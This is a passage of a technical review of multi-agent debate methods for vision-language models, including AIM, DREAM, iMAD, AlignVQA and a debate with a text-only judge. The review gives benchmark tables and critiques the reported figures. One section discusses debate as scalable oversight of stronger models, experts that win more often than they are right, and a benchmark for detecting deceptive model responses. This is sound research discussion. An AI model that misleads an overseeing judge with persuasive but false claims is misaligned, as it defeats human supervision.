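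The structured response matters for the full router. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on GQA fell to 77.1%, slightly below a fixed combination of text and crops. The router tolerates some errors in the response. When they set the confidence of every wrong first answer to the maximum, GQA accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.6%.

With the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, AIM beat the best fixed combination by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 2.4 points with Gemini. Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's debates succeed on different questions depending on the form of exchange, so there is more to gain from choosing the right form for each question. They do not report how many questions at least one combination answers correctly, which would be the upper limit for any router.

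Saving tokens doesn't always save time. AIM took 16.4 seconds per question on GQA, compared with 8.4 for text and 10.0 for text with crops. Crops add few tokens for still images, but video clips add many more. On NextQA, a set of questions about videos, exchanging clips used about 100,000 tokens per question, two and a half times as many as text, and raised accuracy from 72.4% to 75.2%.

### What FaithScore measures

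*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure hallucination in free-form answers without a reference answer. The method picks out the descriptive parts of an answer, splits them into single facts, and checks each against the image. For example, "A brown dog sits on the bench" contains separate claims about the dog, its colour, the bench and the dog's position.

On GQA, combinations with higher accuracy mostly had higher FaithScores, which fits the idea that agents invent details when their messages lack evidence. The link is weaker on OKVQA. Adding graphs to text raised the FaithScore from 0.67 to 0.78 but left accuracy at 89.8%.

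One reason is that FaithScore counts a correct inference as a hallucination if the image doesn't show it directly. Asked why a person on a sports field wore orange and black, AIM inferred from the players' blue clothing that the person was a referee. The answer was correct but scored only 0.70 because the image doesn't directly show the person's role. In another case, AIM correctly identified an apple pie from its colour and the lines on top, and scored 0.67. FaithScore also gives no extra weight to the fact that decides the answer, so an agent asked how many forks are on a table can miscount them and still score well by describing the rest of the table accurately.

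### DREAM: the same image at different resolutions

Agents can also lose detail before they exchange anything, because shrinking an image can make small text unreadable. A larger image isn't always better, since it adds many tokens that are irrelevant to the question. *DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the resolution separately for each question, though its agents still communicate in text.

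Before the debate, each agent answers the question at a different resolution, for example half, normal and double size. DREAM measures the uncertainty of each response by its average negative log-likelihood:

ANLL = −(1/n) · Σ log p(t),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the response and p(t) is the probability the model gave to token *t*. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the ANLL would be about 0.11, and at 0.8 it would be about 0.22. An agent counts as confident if its ANLL is at least one standard deviation below the group's average. The resolutions for the debate then depend on the confident agents.

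- If there are none, every agent gets the image at all resolutions.
- If there is one, every agent gets the image at that agent's resolution.
- If there are several and they agree, they keep their own resolutions, and any other agents get the image at all of these.
- If they disagree, every agent gets the resolutions behind the majority answer, or all the confident agents' resolutions if there is no majority.

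In one example, the question was whether a photograph shows the Ringkirche, a church. In the ordinary debate, the agents described pink flowers and a bumblebee that were not in the photograph. In DREAM's trial round, the ANLL was lowest at double size (0.11, compared with 0.26 at normal size and 0.24 at half size), so the debate used the double-size image. The agents then correctly answered yes.

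The published rule doesn't fit all the reported results. Unless all the numbers in a set are equal, at most half can lie a full standard deviation below their average, so with three agents, as in the main experiments, normally no more than one can be confident. The last two cases should therefore almost never occur, yet Nguyen and colleagues report that confident agents disagreed on 64% of the MathVision questions they analysed. They also tested a fixed threshold and may have used it for this analysis. Under the rule as written, all three agents would nearly always debate with the same images.

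DREAM's other component acts after the debate and is meant to recover good answers that agents gave up under pressure from the others. DREAM restores an agent's earlier answer if the agent's last response is less certain by more than half the standard deviation of that agent's ANLL over the rounds. A judge then makes the final choice.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six benchmarks, with 500 questions from each.

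| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 33.5 | 45.2 | 49.7 | 44.3 |
| Self-consistency, five answers | 33.5 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| Ordinary debate | 43.9 | 47.0 | 48.9 | 43.7 |
| DREAM | 45.4 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 46.9 |

DREAM beat ordinary debate by 1.5 to 3.2 points. It also beat a single answer for all four models, while ordinary debate did so for only two. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it used about 30% more prompt tokens than ordinary debate.

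Choosing the resolution accounts for the smaller part of this gain, adding 0.7 to 1.3 points on its own for the three models in the ablation. In a separate test, the debating agents reasoned in different ways. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, restoring answers while keeping every image at half size scored 49.45%, and full DREAM scored 49.5%. With InternVL3-8B, the scores were 49.9% and 50.4%.

The gain from restoring answers is uncertain because it depends heavily on the threshold. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a threshold of half a standard deviation gave the reported 50.2%, but a quarter gave 43.3% and a full standard deviation gave 45.3%, both worse than ordinary debate. These differences are surprisingly large, because in a three-round debate, changing the threshold within this range affects only agents whose last response was neither their most nor their least certain. Nguyen and colleagues also appear to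 have compared thresholds on the same questions they used for the main results, so the best threshold may do less well on new questions.

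## A judge that cannot see the image

A text-only model can't check a description against an image, but it may be able to tell which of two conflicting descriptions is more believable. In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested this by having two VLMs argue about an image while a text-only judge decided which was right. Cherian and colleagues also used text-only models in WISE, but had them give the solvers feedback instead of a verdict.

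The debaters don't revise their answers, so the method is closer to the one Irving and colleagues proposed for supervising AI than to most systems for VLMs. The judge stands in for a supervisor, such as a person, who can't check everything a more capable system reports.

### How the debates work

The debaters, or "experts", are four VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The questions are 2,374 yes/no questions from MME, 847 multiple-choice questions from MMMU and 540 from MathVista.

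1. All four experts answer every question. For each of the six possible pairs, the questions on which the two answers differ form a disagreement set, and only these go to debate.
2. Each expert writes a description of the image.
3. In the first round, each expert lists observations from the image and uses them to argue for its answer.
4. In the second round, each expert has both arguments in its prompt and responds to its opponent.
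5. The judge scores every observation from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility. It keeps those with full marks, checks them against the same expert's description of the image, and picks an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it can pick an option that neither expert defended.

Earlier experiments usually assigned each debater a side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer and gave each debater one to defend. A model may then have to argue for an answer it would reject. Adhikari and Lapata wanted to avoid this role-playing, which is also awkward when a question has more than two options. The drawback of their rule is that an answer goes unchallenged when both experts agree on it.

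Kenton and colleagues also analysed an intermediate version, "open debate", in which one debater defends its own answer and the other has to oppose it. This ensures that every answer is challenged, but the opponent has to argue for a falsehood whenever the first debater is right.

A model defending its own answer can still argue incoherently. In one published debate, the two Molmo models disagreed about whether New Jersey or Georgia has more hospital beds per million people, on a map where darker shades mean more beds. In the first round, one model wrote that Georgia was darker and the other that New Jersey was. In the second round, each made the opposite claim about the shades but still defended its original answer. A text-only judge can tell that both models contradicted themselves, but not which state is darker.

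### Debate compared with a single expert

In consultancy, one expert argues for its answer without an opponent, and the judge asks it questions. Comparing consultancy with debate tests whether the judge needs an opponent or only an explanation. Adhikari and Lapata ran both methods for two rounds on the same disagreements. The table gives accuracy in per cent on each expert's disagreements with the other three.

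| Expert | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Debate beats consultancy by 12.8 points for the weakest expert but only 0.6 for the strongest. The 0.6-point gap is about 25 of Qwen's 4,176 disagreements, too few to show that an opponent helps when the strongest expert is the consultant.

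Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy is a weak baseline when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Adhikari and Lapata's consultants defend their own answers, but only on questions where another expert disagrees. The two Molmo models are wrong on more than 60% of these questions, so consultancy would probably do better on ordinary questions.

Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often each expert was right with how often it convinced the judge. In consultancy, every expert except Qwen won much more often than it was right. They call such experts "deceptive", although the term doesn't imply intent. In debate, the two rates were roughly equal, but LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the datasets where it was more accurate. Equal rates don't prove that the judge decided each case correctly, since an expert that is right 40% of the time could win 40% of its debates on questions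 it got wrong.

The judge raised accuracy the most on MMMU, which was hard for all four experts. On MME, it lowered accuracy when one expert was much better than the other, as with Qwen and Molmo-7B-O.

The published figures show why that pair is difficult for the judge. Qwen's accuracy on MME is 12.8 points higher than Molmo's, or about 304 more correct answers. The two models disagree on 670 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time because there are only two possible answers. Qwen is therefore right on about 487 of these questions and Molmo on about 183. Always trusting Qwen would score 73% on them, but the judge has no information about which model is generally stronger.

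Always trusting the stronger expert is a useful baseline for the other pairs too, but the paper doesn't report it. If the averages in the table count every disagreement equally, this rule would score about 52% over all six pairs, and choosing an expert at random would score 42%. The judge scores 59%, so it extracts useful information from the debates.

### The gain over a whole dataset

The gain on questions where the experts disagree is larger than the overall gain, because debate leaves all the other answers unchanged. The overall gain is the gain on those questions multiplied by their share of all questions.

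Qwen answers 3,761 questions and has three possible opponents, which gives 11,283 combinations of question and opponent. It disagrees with its opponent in 4,176 of these, or 37%. Debate raises accuracy on them from 55.0% to 60.5%, so the overall gain is

0.37 × 5.5 ≈ 2.0 points.

Qwen alone scores 73.0% on all three datasets together, and debate would bring this to about 75.0%. By the same calculation, Molmo-7B-O's gain of 28.6 points on disagreements becomes a gain of 11.7 points overall, from 58.6% to 70.4%. That is a large improvement, but the resulting score is still lower than Qwen's without debate.

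Adhikari and Lapata don't compare debate with a vote among the four experts or with self-consistency on Qwen. Debate's gain of two points is small enough that either might match it. Each debate takes nine model calls: two answers, two descriptions, four arguments and a judgement.

### What the judge could do without the debate

The judge has more than four times as many parameters as each expert and was specially trained in reasoning. It is the weaker model only because it lacks the image. Some questions hardly need the image. An MMMU example asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. The image shows the molecule, but a model that knows its formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that oxygen runs out first, after four molecules.

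The judge's own knowledge could therefore explain part of the gain, especially on MMMU. Having the judge answer from the question alone, or from the two descriptions without the arguments, would measure this, but Adhikari and Lapata report neither control.

Kenton and colleagues did include a judge that answers alone. Their main debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On MMMU questions, where the judge also had the image, debate was significantly better than consultancy but not significantly different from the judge answering alone. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped weaker judges slightly or not at all, and it lowered accuracy when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

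Debate was more useful when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. All but the weakest judge then did better with a debate than alone, but every judge did best when given the article. This suggests giving the judge the image in ordinary VQA, where the goal is accurate answers. Withholding it makes sense as a test of supervision.

### Judgements as training data

Adhikari and Lapata also used the debates to train VLMs. They prompted the judge model to turn each judgement into a short explanation of the answer, written as if it could see the image. They then trained VLMs to produce these explanations and answers from the question and image. Training used no answer key, and each test used a dataset left out of training.

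The table gives accuracy before and after training on explanations from debates. The last column gives the overall result after training on explanations from consultancy.

| Model | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Overall, debate | Overall, consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.5 → 36.6 | 69.1 → 75.4 | 33.7 → 44.4 | 56.0 → 62.3 | 50.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46.4 → 49.4 | 74.6 → 85.4 | 68.5 → 70.2 | 67.4 → 75.2 | 74.2 |
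| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.5 → 51.1 | 77.5 → 87.8 | 56.7 → 53.0 | 67.1 → 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.6 → 51.9 | 82.9 → 87.4 | 70.3 → 71.5 | 73.0 → 77.2 | 75.2 |

Overall accuracy rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points, more than debate itself would add for Qwen2.5-VL. Two of the models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, had not taken part in any debate. The overall figures depend heavily on MME, which accounts for 63% of the questions. Qwen2-VL got worse on MathVista.

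For the three stronger models, most of the gain also appears with consultancy, the control condition. Debate leads consultancy by 0.6 to 2.0 points for these models and by 11.9 points for LLaVA-1.5, which consultancy made worse. Debate used half as many training examples, because each disagreement produces one debate but two consultancies. The smaller leads are uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), LLaVA-OneVision scored 82.1% on MME after training on debates, 3.3 points less than in the published version, which used different training settings.

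The models improved even though about 41% of the judge's verdicts they learned from were wrong. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the style of reasoning. Explanations written by a larger reasoning model might help a small VLM even without a debate. Training on explanations that the judge wrote from the image descriptions alone would test this.

Training on the judge's claims about images is also risky because the judge never saw the images. One explanation describes a blue umbrella as directly below a black one and partly hidden because of the camera angle. The judge must have either taken these details from the experts or made them up. Adhikari and Lapata did not measure whether training increased hallucination.

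### The argument for a weaker judge

The argument for this kind of supervision is that a false claim about an image is harder to defend when the opponent can see the image. This argument depends on four premises.

1. At least one debater has the right answer.
2. That debater notices what is false in its opponent's account and points it out.
3. The false account then shows more gaps or contradictions than the true one.
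4. The judge can recognise these from the text and gives them more weight than confidence or detail.

The first premise fails when both debaters misread the image. The published figures are enough to calculate how often this happens on MME, which has 2,374 questions. Qwen2.5-VL is right on about 1,968 questions and LLaVA-OneVision on 1,771, for a total of 3,739 correct answers. They disagree on 625 questions, and one model is right on each. The other 3,114 correct answers come from questions both models get right, so there are 1,557 such questions. That leaves 2,374 − 625 − 1,557 = 192 questions on which both are wrong.

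These 192 questions account for 47% of Qwen's errors, and none of them goes to debate, so even a perfect judge could raise this pair's accuracy only to 91.9%. If the two models made mistakes independently, they would share only about 103 errors. Different training helps, but VLMs from different families still tend to fail on the same images.

On multiple-choice questions, two experts can disagree and both be wrong. This happened in about three in ten disagreements on these questions, under the same assumption about the averages as before. The judge may then choose another option, but it has to rely on its own reasoning or on clues in two mistaken accounts.

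If the experts had to debate even the questions on which they agree, some of their shared errors would come before the judge. Kenton and colleagues' open debate works this way. Its judges were much better than judges in consultancy at rejecting a debater's wrong choice, but also somewhat more likely to reject a right one. Qwen and LLaVA are right on 89% of the MME questions on which they agree, so even a small rise in rejected right answers could cancel the benefit of catching shared errors.

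The second and third premises are more plausible for lies than for honest mistakes. A liar has to keep an invented account consistent, but a VLM that mistakes a knife handle for a fork can describe the image as its encoder represents it. In the dinner-table example, the true and false objections are both consistent, and the true one is less detailed.

### Persuasive detail and unverifiable evidence

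Detail can mislead even judges that can see the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had VLMs choose between two answers to an image question and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 points lower when people preferred the less informative answer, usually because the other contained an error, than when they preferred the more informative one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 40.6 points lower.

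In one case, the question was the name of a park. One answer correctly stated that the image didn't show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly. Length explains only part of this bias. After Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long, GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points.

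These judges also made little use of the image. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people only from 66.5% to 65.5%. To fix this, Zou and colleagues have the judge first use the image to write a corrected answer and then compare both candidates with it, which a text-only judge can't do. Adhikari and Lapata's prompt may strengthen the bias, because it tells the judge to treat more detailed observations as more credible. However, Zou and colleagues' answers came without rebuttals. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that the bench had no inscription.

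Whether that rebuttal would help the judge depends on whether the judge can check it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual-pattern puzzles presented as grids. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions) by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

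The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was only about as good as the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked far less once it had the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

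When the judge has no image, a VLM debater easily meets the first condition, but the second is harder. Like WISE's text-only reviewers, the judge can check reasoning but can't check statements about the image against the image itself. It can only compare them with one another and with what is usually true, and what is usually true is a poor guide when the image is unusual.

The judge can miss even errors in logic. In one of Adhikari and Lapata's examples, the question is whether there are fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One expert counted two grey cars and one minivan and concluded that there were fewer cars. The judge rejected the argument because the expert's description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky, but it didn't object to the faulty comparison.

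Irving and colleagues anticipated the problem of evidence that a judge can't verify. They wrote that debate works only if debaters can't lie about the parts of the question they reveal. For example, nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. In their own experiments, debaters revealed real pixels. In Kenton and colleagues' tasks based on articles, a tool verified that quotations came from the article. Adhikari and Lapata's judge has no such safeguard, and they suggest giving it partial access to the image in future work.

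*Debate with Images* (2025) ties the arguments more closely to the image by requiring agents to support their claims with visual evidence as they debate whether a model's response is deceptive. The paper distinguishes deception from hallucination, which involves no attempt to mislead. Its test set, MM-DeceptionBench, covers six kinds of deception involving images and text. With GPT-4o, the method raised accuracy against human judgements by a factor of 1.25 and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, by a factor of 1.5. Human judgements are an imperfect standard here because visual evidence can show that a statement is false, but people still have to infer whether the model meant to mislead.

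## iMAD: debating only when it is likely to help

EAGLE needs answers from three models to decide whether to debate a question. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) decides from a single agent's answer, so most questions skip the debate. The same researchers built AIM, which chooses how agents communicate rather than whether they debate.

### The cost of debating everything

Fan and colleagues first ran a debate on every question in six datasets, using Liang and colleagues' format of an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The table compares the debate's answers with a single agent's, as percentages of all questions.

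| Dataset | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right both times | Wrong both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-v2 (photographs) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 71.8 | 13.3 |
| OKVQA (outside knowledge) | 4.9 | 3.4 | 84.9 | 6.8 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 7.9 | 4.5 | 81.5 | 6.1 |
| MedQA (medical exams, text) | 11.9 | 6.6 | 70.0 | 11.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects, text) | 6.9 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 6.3 |
| GSM8K (maths, text) | 19.1 | 14.0 | 57.3 | 9.6 |

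On the three VQA datasets, 85 to 92% of debates did not change whether the answer was correct. On VQA-v2, debate corrected 41% of the wrong answers but made 7% of the right ones wrong. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points but used about four times as many tokens. A perfect selector would have triggered debate only for the 9.2% of questions that debate corrects, raising accuracy by 9.2 points.

### From a self-critique to a decision

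iMAD tries to find those questions in five steps.

1. One agent answers the question with its reasoning. It then has to argue against its own answer, confirm a final choice, and state its confidence in both positions.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the question, the reasoning and the self-critique. They include the number of hedging words such as "maybe", contrasts such as "however", the stated confidence, the complexity of the sentences and the type of question.
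3. A small neural network, the classifier, turns the features into a score *p* between 0 and 1. A high score means that a debate is probably unnecessary.
4. If *p* is at least 0.7, iMAD returns the agent's answer. Otherwise, an affirmative debater defends that answer, and a negative debater looks for faults and can propose another option.
5. After each round, a judge either picks a side or calls for another round. If five rounds pass without a decision, the judge has to choose among the options raised in the debate.

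For image questions, every agent, including the judge, receives the image. The first agent is prompted to answer from the image, the debaters to support their claims with visual evidence, and the judge to check the arguments against the image. The prompts also present every question as multiple-choice, although VQA-v2 and OKVQA normally use free-form answers, so the scores aren't comparable with standard results on those datasets.

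The classifier's features all describe text, so it has no access to the image. If an agent wrongly writes that there are four forks "although the one by the window may be hidden", the hedge could trigger a debate. But the agent might instead write that each of the four places has a fork, and then the wording contains no sign of the mistake.

The self-critique supplied many of the most informative features. Without it, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.9% on VQA-v2 and from 84.8% to 77.6% on GSM8K.

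### Training the classifier

Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on answers to two other datasets, PubMedQA (medical texts) and GQA (images). They labelled each example by whether the single agent's answer was right. They also tried labelling examples by whether a debate had corrected the answer, which is closer to what iMAD needs to predict, but this worked poorly. Debate corrected the answer in only 6 to 9% of examples, and nearly identical self-critiques could get opposite labels because debates vary from run to run.

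The training loss has three parts:

L = L(focal) + 6·L(hesitation) + 5·ECE.

The focal loss is −(1 − p)²·log p for a right answer and −2p²·log(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the classifier's score. The loss is 3.73 for a wrong answer with a score of 0.9, but 1.87 for a right answer with a score of 0.1. Training therefore penalizes the classifier more for skipping a needed debate than for starting an unnecessary one.

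The hesitation term uses a second network output, *u*, meant to measure how hesitant the text is. Fan and colleagues say the term penalises wrong answers with a high *p* and little hesitation. The published formula does the opposite, because the penalty for wrong answers with a high *p* is u², which grows with hesitation. The code may differ from the formula.

ECE stands for expected calibration error. A score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. To calculate the error, one sorts the *n* answers into bins by score and averages the gaps:

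ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) · |accuracy(b) − score(b)|,

where n(b) is the number of answers in bin *b*, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average score. On VQA-v2, training with any one part of the loss gave 78.1 to 79.1%, any two gave 79.7 to 79.8%, and all three gave 81.3%.

### Accuracy and tokens

The tables give accuracy and the average number of tokens per question, counting both input and output. Self-consistency used five answers.

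| Method (image questions) | VQA-v2 | OKVQA | ScienceQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 77.5%, 2,245 | 88.3%, 1,945 | 86.0%, 1,720 |
| Self-consistency | 77.6%, 14,013 | 89.2%, 11,031 | 86.2%, 9,833 |
| Debate on every question | 81.0%, 8,796 | 89.8%, 7,803 | 89.4%, 6,777 |
| iMAD | 81.3%, 3,489 | 90.3%, 2,601 | 90.8%, 2,893 |

| Method (text questions) | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
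| Single agent | 76.6%, 653 | 86.8%, 764 | 71.3%, 618 |
| Self-consistency | 77.3%, 3,482 | 88.2%, 3,772 | 74.5%, 3,622 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9%, 4,034 | 89.5%, 3,348 | 76.4%, 3,446 |
| iMAD | 82.0%, 1,300 | 89.2%, 1,010 | 84.8%, 1,025 |

On image questions, iMAD used 57 to 67% fewer tokens than debating every question and scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher. The paper's headline figures, savings of up to 92% and gains of up to 13.5 points, come from text datasets. The 92% saving is also relative to GroupDebate, a five-agent method that uses more tokens.

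Self-consistency may have been at an unfair disadvantage. Fan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 by default. If they did so for self-consistency too, its five answers would have been nearly identical, and voting over them could hardly have helped.

### Which debates the classifier triggers

The next table shows what happened to the questions the classifier sent to debate, again as a percentage of all questions. The last column gives the repairs iMAD missed by skipping a debate.

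| Dataset | Debated | Repaired | No change in correctness | Spoiled | Missed repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-v2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| OKVQA | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| ScienceQA | 10.1 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| MedQA | 13.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| MMLU | 7.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 21.9 | 16.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

More than half of the debates iMAD triggered on image questions corrected a wrong answer, compared with fewer than one in ten when every question was debated. On VQA-v2 and OKVQA, iMAD still missed about half of the wrong answers that debate could have corrected. It beat debating every question mainly because it made fewer correct answers wrong. On VQA-v2, it changed 0.4% of answers from right to wrong, compared with 5.7% when every question was debated.

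The classifier is surprisingly good at skipping errors that debate cannot repair. On VQA-v2, it sent 47% of the repairable errors to debate but only 3% of the unrepairable ones, although its training labels didn't distinguish between the two. Fan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that errors backed by fluent, confident reasoning are also the hardest to correct. That is plausible, but a difference this large should be replicated.

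### Tokens per extra right answer

For 1,000 VQA-v2 questions, a single agent gets 775 right and uses 2.245 million tokens. Debating every question gets 810 right with 8.796 million tokens, so each of the 35 extra right answers costs

(8,796,000 − 2,245,000) / 35 ≈ 187,000 tokens.

iMAD gets 813 right with 3.489 million tokens, so each of its 38 extra right answers costs

(3,489,000 − 2,245,000) / 38 ≈ 33,000 tokens.

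| Dataset | Debate on every question | iMAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-v2 | 187,000 | 33,000 |
| OKVQA | 391,000 | 33,000 |
| ScienceQA | 149,000 | 24,000 |
| MedQA | 64,000 | 12,000 |
| MMLU | 96,000 | 10,000 |
| GSM8K | 55,000 | 3,000 |

Some of the reported token counts are hard to believe. On GSM8K, iMAD's average output was 203 tokens, the same as the single agent's, even though iMAD also writes a self-critique and debates more than a fifth of the questions.

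The results with newer models raise a similar doubt about the token savings. With Qwen 3.0 on VQA-v2, iMAD raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.4% and added 438 tokens per question, while a full debate averaged 81,618. If the gain came from debates, at least 29 in every 1,000 questions must have been debated. Those debates would have had to use, on average, less than a fifth of the tokens of a full debate, although the selected questions should be the difficult ones. With GPT-5 nano, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.1%, and by the same calculation the debates would have had to use less than half the full-debate average. The accuracy gains may well be real, but the reported token savings need checking.

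### Confidence as the trigger

A simpler method is to trigger debate when the model's confidence is low. Fan and colleagues argue against relying on confidence alone because wrong answers often came with high confidence scores. DOWN, an earlier method that debates only when confidence is below a threshold, scored 78.6% on VQA-v2, 2.7 points below iMAD, and used 3,262 tokens. But Fan and colleagues ran DOWN with a threshold from its original paper instead of tuning it for these datasets.

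Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) had better results with confidence in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, though only on text. Their system, LASE, uses the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer rather than the model's stated confidence, and consults a second agent if any of these tokens is too uncertain. In a sample of 2,000 maths answers, accuracy was 85.5% at the highest confidence level (0.99 or above) and 50.9% below 0.50.

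On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, LASE with Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and debate on every problem scored 74.8% with 11,800. LASE beat the vote by only four problems, so the reduction in tokens is the more important result. Like iMAD, LASE can't catch confident errors, and about one in seven of its most confident answers was wrong.

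Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, also found that debating only some cases can work better than debating all of them. Their task was to decide whether one statement in an essay supports or attacks another. The average F1 score over the classes was 0.562 without debate, 0.561 with debate on every pair, and 0.585 with debate on the 14% of pairs where the model was least confident. They appear to have chosen the confidence threshold on the test set, and much of the gain came from a class with only 42 examples.

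Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when to debate. If a model is right 78% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.78, its calibration error is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration does help in choosing a threshold, because a confidence of 0.7 then corresponds to the same accuracy for different models.

### AlignVQA: debate as a way to correct confidence

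In *Refine and Align*, Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2026) use debate to improve the confidence attached to an answer. Their system, AlignVQA, has two stages.

In the first stage, four small VLMs answer the question, each with a different prompt. One reasons step by step, one breaks the question into smaller ones, one is prompted to search for information, and one first writes out relevant knowledge. An agent's confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This equals e^(−ANLL), where ANLL is the uncertainty measure in DREAM. GPT-3.5 then groups answers that mean the same thing.

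In the second stage, general agents debate these answers. The system assigns each agent an answer to defend, and assigns more common answers more often. The agents write arguments and rate one another's arguments for logic, factual accuracy and clarity. Each agent then receives one argument for its answer and one against it, with the ratings, and gives a final answer and a new confidence. The system returns the majority answer with the average confidence of the agents that chose it.

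In the paper's example, three agents identify a fish as a cardinalfish, with an average confidence of 0.83, while a fourth answers "black howler", a monkey, with a confidence of 0.90. Choosing the answer with the highest average confidence would give "black howler". The debate ends with cardinalfish at a confidence of 0.91, though a plain vote would also have given that answer.

Pandey and colleagues also train the first-stage agents with a loss called AlignCal:

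L = p(y)·(1 − p(max)) + (1 − p(y))·p(max),

where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the right answer and p(max) is the probability of its preferred answer. If the model gives the right answer 0.9, the loss is 0.18. If it gives a wrong answer 0.9 and the right one 0.05, the loss is 0.86. They add this to a focal loss similar to the one in iMAD.

The table covers ScienceQA and the yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. Lower calibration error is better.

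| System | ScienceQA accuracy (%) | ScienceQA ECE | VQA-RAD accuracy (%) | VQA-RAD ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.2 | 0.335 | 47.0 | 0.232 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.0 | 0.398 | 59.4 | 0.375 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.7 | 0.302 | 69.0 | 0.295 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 76.0 | 0.574 | 58.0 | 0.134 |
| Debate, untrained agents | 72.8 | 0.270 | 65.7 | 0.146 |
| Debate, focal loss only | 74.4 | 0.180 | 68.5 | 0.073 |
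| Debate, focal loss and AlignCal | 76.1 | 0.055 | 68.2 | 0.098 |

Pandey and colleagues report that debate lowered the calibration error on VQA-RAD from 0.375 to 0.146, but 0.375 is the error of Gemma, the worst-calibrated of the four models on that dataset. Phi-4 alone had a lower error than the debate. On ScienceQA, the best-calibrated model had an error of 0.302, and debate lowered it only to 0.270. On each dataset, one of the four models was more accurate alone than the untrained debate.

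Training explains most of the remaining improvement. On ScienceQA, Gemma trained with both losses had an error of 0.058 by itself, almost the same as the full debate's 0.055. The extended version of *Refine and Align* (2025) reports an error of 0.093 on VQA-RAD for LLaVA-OneVision with the same training, slightly lower than the debate's 0.098. The training examples came from the same two datasets as the test questions, so the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of images.

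Other small models did well on ScienceQA without any of this. InternVL-4B scored 84% with a calibration error of 0.021, although its error on VQA-RAD was 0.681. Adding debate rounds to AlignVQA made calibration worse, raising the error from 0.146 to 0.188. The system took 40 seconds per question on VQA-RAD and 120 on ScienceQA, partly because the agents ran one after another. That is too slow for checking whether a debate is worth the computation.

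### Choosing a caption instead of revising it

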